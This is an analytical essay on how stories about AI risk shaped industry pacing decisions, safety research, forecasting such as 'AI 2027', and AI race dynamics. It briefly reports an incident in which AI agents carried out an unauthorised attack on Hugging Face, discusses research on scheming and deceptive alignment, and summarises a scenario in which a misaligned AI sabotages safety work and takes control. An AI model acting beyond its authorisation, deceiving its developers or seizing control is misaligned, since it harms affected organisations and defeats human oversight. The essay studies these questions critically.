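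Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asked for laws, including mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Slowing down may reduce the United States' lead less than he fears, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from if American companies held back their newest models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

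Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that large Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing models. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that by early December its newest was GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

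In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to Amodei's "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them. He thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, and that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and he now wants Congress to require the practices he once hoped would spread through competition.

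### The story or the summer's incidents?

The dates rule out some explanations of this shift. Hassabis made his proposal by 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked it, so public alarm about the attack cannot have prompted the proposal. Siegler described a slowdown three weeks before Coxon resigned, and Altman wrote on 12 September that OpenAI had been discussing the pace for weeks, so Coxon did not start the slowdown. He probably did much more to publicize it, and he may have influenced when Amodei published.

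Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon also thought warnings like the attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

The 2023 letter already warned of losing control of AI, and many of its signatories were well known, yet no leading company paused. A frightening story with famous supporters was evidently not enough by itself. By 2026 the models were also far more capable and voters were more worried, so the incidents alone may not explain the different response. Company leaders may also have had commercial reasons to want rivals to slow down, or to want regulation they could shape.

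People still had to interpret the attack. Amodei admits that it is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Someone who had never thought about misaligned AI could have seen an ordinary hack and asked for better passwords, but people who had spent years warning about systems that pursue the wrong goals saw a small version of a disaster they expected. Campaigners against nuclear tests had similarly explained why a sick fishing crew mattered to parents in Missouri.

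The incidents and faster progress probably explain most of the change in the companies' behaviour, but the older story helps explain why their leaders treated a contained security failure as a reason to slow the whole industry. The story's influence is hard to measure because the people making these decisions had known it for a decade or more.

### Safety research without extinction

Much of the technical work does not depend on that story. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred image that a system can misread. Other papers covered deliberate attacks, or how a robot can learn by trial and error without breaking things. The few papers directly about existential risk belonged to the smallest of the eight groups.

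Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering work. They left out forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing, and their search ended in November 2023. Their review is therefore better evidence of how much safety research exists outside the extinction narrative than of how common that narrative is.

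A paper's subject also doesn't reveal why someone wrote it. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on practical accidents and one of the 11 papers they used to find others. He now says he got involved in this work when he was asking himself whether he should be in AI at all. A researcher may take up a problem because of the extinction story, but engineers who think the story is nonsense can still use the solution.

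*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct view of researchers' concerns. Its survey asked what one thing about AI worried them most and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. But they counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some answers may fall into more than one category. Researchers can also take a risk seriously without ranking it first. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar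 disempowerment, and many could have agreed while worrying more about fraud.

Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and their answers may be out of date because they gave them two years before the incidents of 2026. Even so, a field that recruited only people motivated by concern about extinction would probably miss most of the researchers who could help.

Ordinary motives give people more reason to work on some problems than others. A company that sells medical software has good reason to make it work reliably on blurred X-rays. But before AI agents began acting on their own, few customers would have paid anyone to study whether a future model might resist being shut down. The extinction story is probably most valuable for problems like this, which someone needs to work on before there is a market for the answer.

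### A broad or a narrow coalition

People in AI safety disagree about whether to ally with people who have more everyday worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they should. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, while many more Americans are anxious about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Leading the Future, a political network funded by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Campaigners who can't match that money need votes, and few voters are mainly concerned with superintelligence.

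The field also has a reputation for being closed to outsiders. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, "being too insular" was among the main mistakes they saw in their community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that if people hear about safety only in connection with extinction, those who doubt the extinction argument may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

Supporters of a narrow coalition fear that everyday concerns will crowd extinction risk out of any law that passes. A bill to protect children from chatbots could satisfy most members of a broad coalition and do nothing about AI that improves itself. Allies may also have opposite long-term goals. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports a slower pace on the grounds that smooth progress is ultimately faster. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist could vote with Rao this year,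 but the alliance would be short-lived.

The test ban is evidence for both sides of the debate. Parents who feared fallout and campaigners who feared nuclear war both wanted testing to stop, and together they had far more influence than the Franck committee's private report. But the treaty gave the parents most of what they wanted. Once the tests moved underground, public interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply, and the arms race continued.

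A broad coalition looks worthwhile when one measure addresses several concerns. Outside evaluators and mandatory incident reports would help both people worried about cyberattacks this year and those worried about superintelligence. About two-thirds of the researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their effects, a view people can hold without believing that AI threatens extinction.

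Other measures matter mainly to people who fear losing control of AI. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This would do little for an accountant worried about losing her job to a model already on sale. Specialists will probably have to argue for this waiting period themselves, even if millions of people support everything else they propose.

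## How a motivating story can distort judgement

Specialists who ask for burdensome measures that few voters care about, such as Amodei's waiting period, need to be right about the danger. Many of them first encountered that danger in a story. Stories can make a future seem more likely than the evidence warrants, and people who share a story may stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

### Why a detailed future seems more likely

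In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more probable than a suspension for any reason.

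Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called the error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion makes the story more coherent by giving the superpowers a reason to fall out, but each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

No forecaster saw both questions, so those who read about Poland may simply have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked. But people also make the mistake when they answer both questions. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the share of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the share who had had a heart attack.

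Yudkowsky discussed the Polish example in an early essay, *Burdensome Details*, and warned of "futurists spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". So the rationalist community knew about the problem long before its members wrote the best-known stories about AI.

Suppose that a story about an AI takeover has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened:

1. Companies automate AI research.
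2. Automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years.
3. The superintelligence has goals that nobody intended.
4. Its developers fail to notice in time.
5. It takes control.

If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 33% chance of coming true (0.8⁵). A reader who finds every step convincing may still finish the story feeling at least 80% sure of the ending. Small changes in the probability of each step also have a large effect on the result. The story has a 59% chance of coming true if each step is 90% likely, and a 17% chance if each is 70% likely.

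The chance of a takeover is higher than this story's 33%, because AI might take control in some other way. If there were a 20% chance of that if this story didn't come true, the total would be 46%. People who multiply the probabilities of steps can also set the later ones too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even. Yudkowsky later named this opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy.

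Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability.

### How "AI 2027" came about

The scenario "AI 2027" is the best test of these ideas, because its writers gave dates and numbers and later checked them. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published it with his team at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain nearly automates coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety work, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows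 down for a few months, and its AI turns out to be aligned.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, described the writing process in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. When they began in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but they kept the original dates because shifting the whole plot by a year would have taken a great deal of work. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the drafts to make them more engaging, subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

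According to the *AI 2027* team's own account, reposted by Bmann Consulting, they wrote the scenario one period after another until they reached an ending, rather than choosing an ending and working backwards. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and added the hopeful ending afterwards.

The website also offers detailed forecasts. The team largely calculated its forecasts of computing power first and then wrote the story to fit them. But Lifland says that the forecasts of when AGI would arrive, and how fast it would then improve, came after the story and mainly explained the team's reasoning. A reader could easily assume that the team had calculated those dates first too.

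The team knew that many of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%. Choosing the most likely event at each step would not have made the story realistic. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the scenario probably contains too few surprises.

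Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that people write most fiction to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he tries to start from the present and attach dates to events. On this view, a scenario is one sample from many possible paths. Any exact path is improbable, but writing one out forces people to state assumptions they could otherwise leave vague.

### Readers and critics

Lifland had expected *AI 2027* to get less attention than it did. The legal and security site Lawfare covered the scenario in a podcast, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. A reviewer in Inference Magazine recommended reading it twice, once as a forecast and once as speculative fiction meant to convert readers to the team's "millenarian thought".

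The most detailed criticism came from a blogger called titotal, who examined the model behind the dates. In one version, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. AI could therefore do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, almost regardless of what it can do today. titotal argued that little evidence supported such a curve. Lifland told AXRP that some of these points were good and that the team had adjusted its model, but he disagreed that the whole exercise had little value.

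Kokotajlo's reputation also helped to persuade people. In 2021 he had written predictions called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Alexander claimed in his launch post that "He got it all right", before admitting to several errors of timing. The predictions were unusually good, but many people made forecasts in 2021, and whoever made the most accurate ones was bound to look a little prophetic afterwards. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that the new scenario would turn out less accurate than the old one. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right, which makes sense only if he gives the new scenario less than an 11% chance of matching the old one.

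### The team grades its own predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with what had happened.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
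| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first. This was sensible, and it made their own forecast look worse. The weakest category was how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this low score came mostly from a lower estimate of where things had stood in early 2025, not from slow progress since.

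At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32 months. The rapid improvement that the team placed in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this period to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power to grow more slowly. In July 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace.

Their dates moved in both directions too. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 to 2028 and then, by early 2026, to about 2030. Later that year his team predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. People should change their forecasts when they learn something, so these changes don't prove that the forecasters don't know what they are talking about, as critics sometimes claim. A team that only wanted to protect its story would also have had little reason to publish a low grade. But the changes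 are large enough that no one should put much weight on a particular year.

The grades also cover only the less important predictions. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that readers can check revenue and test scores but can't yet grade the claims about alignment. OpenAI earned slightly more than the scenario predicted, but that is no evidence that a future AI will deceive its developers. A reader impressed by the revenue and test score predictions may still trust the alignment claims more than she should.

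### What the vivid details added and hid

The team learned about their own beliefs by writing out the story. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which people had more than a few months to solve alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic, because governments would have had to cooperate so much. That result is useful, though it may reflect what a few people could imagine in 2024 more than what governments will do. Lifland also thinks that people who enter the field through "AI 2027" have a clearer idea of the danger than those who come by other routes.

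The year in the title had the opposite effect. Lifland says some readers focused on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median. It was close to the most likely single year in their forecasts, which also had a long tail of later dates that the story can't show. For example, the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about one year, while Lifland's median for that step is two years and he gives a 20% chance that it will take ten or more.

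A single well-told story can also draw attention away from others. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote several scenarios with help from an independent group of experts. Several scenarios are harder to remember than one, but a reader who has seen several is less likely to mistake any of them for a prediction.

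### Who stays and who speaks up

A field can become more certain than the evidence warrants even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for AI risk, and 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 50% while the other 900 put it at 5%. The average estimate is 9.5%. If half of the more worried group and 2% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field will have 68 members with an average estimate of 38%. Nobody has changed their mind, but a newcomer who asks people in the field will hear an average estimate four times as high as the average among everyone who studied the case.

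This probably explains part of the gap between the leaders who met in February 2026, whose median was 25%, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 5%. It doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. People in the field have also spent more time on the arguments, so their higher estimate may be justified, just as surgeons have mostly good reasons for believing in surgery more than other people do.

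Newcomers often have to defer to somebody, since few of them can check every argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. But when people pass on borrowed opinions as their own, newcomers may count one source several times.

Careers add further pressure to believe the danger is large. An alignment researcher who came to think it was small might lose her grant, her reason for living in an expensive city and some of her friends, but she could decide it was slightly greater than she had thought without having to change anything in her life. Doubt can also look like disloyalty in a group whose members believe everyone's survival depends on their work. Direct evidence of these pressures is scarce because the people most likely to have felt them have left and are rarely interviewed.

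### What insiders say went wrong

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their community had made. He did the interviews for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, between March 2023 and February 2024.

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
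| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public support | 3 |

These are minimum numbers, since McLean did not ask everyone about every mistake. He chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism of its work.

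One critic, Alex Turner, entered the field after reading Yudkowsky's novel and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He told McLean that people underestimated the "conjunctive burden" of such long and abstract arguments, the problem Tversky and Kahneman described. He also thought Bostrom had made a basic error about reinforcement learning, a method of training AI with rewards, by treating it as inherent in the method that the AI would try to maximise its reward. Turner thinks some trained systems might do so and others might not. He also complained of "hero worship" towards the field's leading thinkers. Evan Hubinger defended the older work, arguing that researchers at the time had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

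Turner's case shows that someone can join the field because of a story and later publicly reject part of it. But he may be unusual, and he rejected particular arguments without leaving the field.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closely people in the field live and work together. Many researchers have friends and partners at AI companies or funding organisations. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, though this did not stop Transformer from publishing the criticism. Researchers in the field often post their results on LessWrong instead of sending them to journals. When the AI professor David Krueger asked why, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

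Most academics dismissed the subject until recently, so the early researchers had few outsiders to talk to. Journals and conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But a group that expects only one chance to get something right needs hostile reviewers more than most groups do.

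In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Trainers who were fond of the apes and lived with them reported having conversations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues noted that a small, tight-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming, and feared that its members might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They still took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that AI agents could do serious unauthorised things outside a staged experiment, but it did not show that the earlier papers had been careful.

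### Is it a religion?

Many outsiders are suspicious of the subject because it reminds them of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the end of the world. Both groups were unhappy with the present world, looked forward to a perfect one, and hoped to enter it in new bodies. For the futurists, this meant copying their minds into machines.

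In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more political argument, connecting the pursuit of AGI with seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and tracing these back to twentieth-century eugenics. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) applies the argument to AI safety as Bostrom and Yudkowsky first conceived it. Torres argues that they wanted superintelligence because they saw it as the best route to the "Promised Land", a universe full of digital people. On this account, an aligned AI is one that brings about their utopia, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe.

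This is a fair description of what some of the founders hoped for, and it helps explain why few of them originally proposed a ban. But it doesn't fit well with what most people now mean by existential risk. The usual definition includes the death of everyone alive, which people can oppose without wanting to colonise the galaxy. Yudkowsky himself now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

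The standard reply is that a claim's resemblance to a myth does not settle whether it is true. Flood myths are common, but an engineer who warns that a dam is about to fail may still be right, and the only way to find out is to inspect the dam. The same applies to an idea's origins. If the founders of AI safety believed in it because they longed for paradise, that would be a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

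The comparison is more useful as a guide to what to check. One worry is that believers reinterpret a failed prophecy to save it. The classic case is Leon Festinger's *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), about a small group that expected a flood in December 1954 and supposedly began to seek converts when it didn't come. Psychologists repeated this memorable story for decades, but in 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from archival records that the group had sought converts before the predicted date and fell apart soon after it.

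"AI 2027" does fairly well on this test, since its writers published numerical predictions in advance and later graded them. It does worse for the years after 2027. In the ending where the company keeps racing, people live comfortably through 2028 and 2029 while the AI, already in control, builds factories and waits, so someone living through those years could not easily tell that ending from the happy one.

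Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an AI passing a safety test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the AI only pretended to be safe. But if failing a test makes misalignment more likely, passing it must make misalignment at least slightly less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI is misaligned, that a misaligned AI would pass the test 80% of the time, and that an aligned one would pass 95% of the time. A failure raises the chance of misalignment to 80%, and a pass lowers it to 46%. A pass is therefore still evidence of safety, though weak evidence when an AI can cheat. People who count both results as evidence of misalignment are no longer testing their belief.

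### Ways to keep a story honest

Navaie proposes eight principles for research on AI safety. Researchers would, among other things, register their plans before an experiment, report failures, match the strength of their claims to their evidence, and have an independent team try to break any major safety result. The requirements would grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly need to label it as conjecture and list the uncertainties, whereas a company using a result to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles.

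To see whether the field needs such rules, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. If the ten were typical, the share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. The count also misses any replication done after a paper was published. Navaie then scored eight influential papers against the principles. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores. Navaie presents this as a proposal that still needs testing, and admits that a company would fall behind its competitors if it were the only one to adopt the rules. He suggests that funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on paying people to refute prominent results.

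People can guard against the conjunction fallacy themselves by estimating counts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and how many had had heart attacks and were over 55, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when people also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone who has just read "AI 2027" could likewise imagine 100 possible futures, then estimate how many include companies automating AI research by 2028, and how many of those also include the AI having goals that nobody intended.

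Public bets also help, because they make people state what would prove them wrong. But the AI Futures Project has had trouble finding varied bets, since most critics wanted to bet on whether AI will improve explosively in 2027 or 2028.

### Hopeful and dismissive stories

The hopeful stories also need many things to go right. For AI to cure most diseases within a decade, companies have to build it soon, it has to do what people want, experiments have to speed up, regulators have to approve the treatments, and patients have to be able to afford them. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, this story has a 33% chance as well. The story is also less specific than "AI 2027" about what should happen along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting very powerful AI by early 2027, but puts the chance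 at only about 6%. It also calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

Some optimists overestimated AI progress in 2025. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the first forecast as mostly false and the second as false. People's general beliefs about AI also seem to affect their specific forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher AI test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later.

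Someone who says that superintelligence won't arrive by 2030 will be right if even one necessary step fails. The story that usually goes with this claim requires more, because progress has to stall, investors have to lose confidence, the companies have to collapse and everyone has to forget the warnings. Each of these could happen without the next. Many internet companies failed in 2000, for instance, but the internet kept growing.

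Sceptics also choose their company and have reputations to protect. A professor who has called AI a fad for ten years would be embarrassed to change her mind. By Todd's count, most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Some sceptics make checkable predictions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. But nobody seems to have written a sceptical counterpart to "AI 2027" that describes an uneventful decade month by month, with test scores and revenues that its critics could check.

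## How warnings can feed the dangers they describe

A warning can be right about a danger and still make it worse. Someone who hears that AI could destroy the world may decide to build it before others do, stop trusting the people who give the warning, or attack somebody. AI models also learn from the warnings, because companies train them on text from the internet. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

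### Fear as a reason to build

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. This doesn't show that they started the company out of fear. Hassabis had worked on video games as a teenager and long wanted to build intelligent machines.

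The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message from May 2015, in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". By June he wanted to create the first general AI, with safety as a basic requirement. In a November email, which OpenAI has also published, he proposed that OpenAI's board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

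Musk testified in court in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015, according to Fortune (2026). The term means someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. Musk had an interest in giving this account, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission. The emails are more convincing because the founders wrote them at the time and in private. But Altman was writing to a rich potential backer whose fears about AI were well known.

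The founders also considered whether their project might backfire. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that giving AI away could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that openness would help it recruit until then. Musk agreed.

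In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. He added that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a critic who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, but the emails make the claim about OpenAI believable.

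Dario Amodei's worries also predate his company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

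It is much harder to say whether all this sped up AI. OpenAI showed with its GPT models how much language models improve as they get larger, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google to release its own chatbot sooner. But Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI in 2015, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have built something like ChatGPT, perhaps a few years later.

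The founders' worries did make them more careful in some ways. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped the method would help make AI safe, and it did make language models better at following instructions. It also helped turn those models into products that millions of people wanted to use, which brought in money to build stronger models.

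The documents are therefore strong evidence that fear of AI helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and weaker evidence that it helped create DeepMind. They don't show how the warnings affected safety overall, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without them. The warnings probably brought forward both powerful AI and research on controlling it.

### Talking a race into existence

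Altman's message of May 2015 is an early example of the race narrative, which holds that advanced AI will be built anyway, so the responsible side must build it first. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that such talk could be dangerous even if no race was under way. A government that believes it is in a race has less reason to talk to its rival, and its rival will notice. If a real race follows, both sides may cut corners on safety, and conflict becomes more likely. The winner might then have more power than anyone should. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to present AI as a shared project for solving common problems.

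A simple game shows when a story could have this effect. Suppose that two countries can each develop AI carefully or race, and that one of them values the four possible outcomes like this:

| Its choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If this country thinks its rival has a 20% chance of racing, being careful is worth 8 on average and racing 7.2, so it should be careful. At 50%, being careful is worth 5 and racing 6. The country should race whenever it puts the chance above one in three. A story that raises its estimate from 20% to 50% would therefore start a race, and the rival could then point to that race as proof that the story had been true.

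If racing against a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so stories about the rival make no difference. People who disagree about the race narrative may therefore really disagree about how much a country would gain from getting superintelligence first. A value of 12 is reasonable if the winner could dominate the world, but even 8 is too high if a hurried superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders.

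Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for the first view in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets from China, and expected the US government to take charge of a national AGI project. He also hoped a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

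Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. The proposal closely resembled what Aschenbrenner had described in his essays, which were widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley. But the commission had been warning about Chinese technology for more than 20 years, and nobody has shown that it got the idea from him.

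The usual reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that rivalry exists whatever people say about it. In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essays. He can't have started that rivalry, but other people were already talking about an AI race, so the dates don't rule out that such talk contributed to it.

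Real rivalry also doesn't mean that a country has to give up safety to keep its lead. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an argument by Scott Alexander, who estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. He also thinks China is concentrating on applications and on copying advances quickly. If he is right, the United States could adopt such rules with little effect on its lead. A six-month pause would have a larger effect, using up most of the lead that ChinaTalk estimated.

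The "missile gap" is an older case of a mistaken story feeding a race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this claim in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, but the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons to build them, including pressure from the air force, so the story was probably only one cause of the build-up.

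The clearest evidence comes from companies rather than countries. Musk and Altman wanted to keep one company from controlling AI, but by founding OpenAI they gave DeepMind a serious competitor. Tom's Hardware describes DeepMind's success as probably one of the major reasons OpenAI exists. OpenAI's founders explicitly gave the race with DeepMind as a reason for spending more. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's researchers, he suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

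### Is extinction a sales pitch?

Critics have often accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit. Alexander describes three versions of the charge. In one, a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous, implying that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing a customer's accounts. In another, the companies want to distract people from plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, where big companies seek rules that only they can afford to follow.

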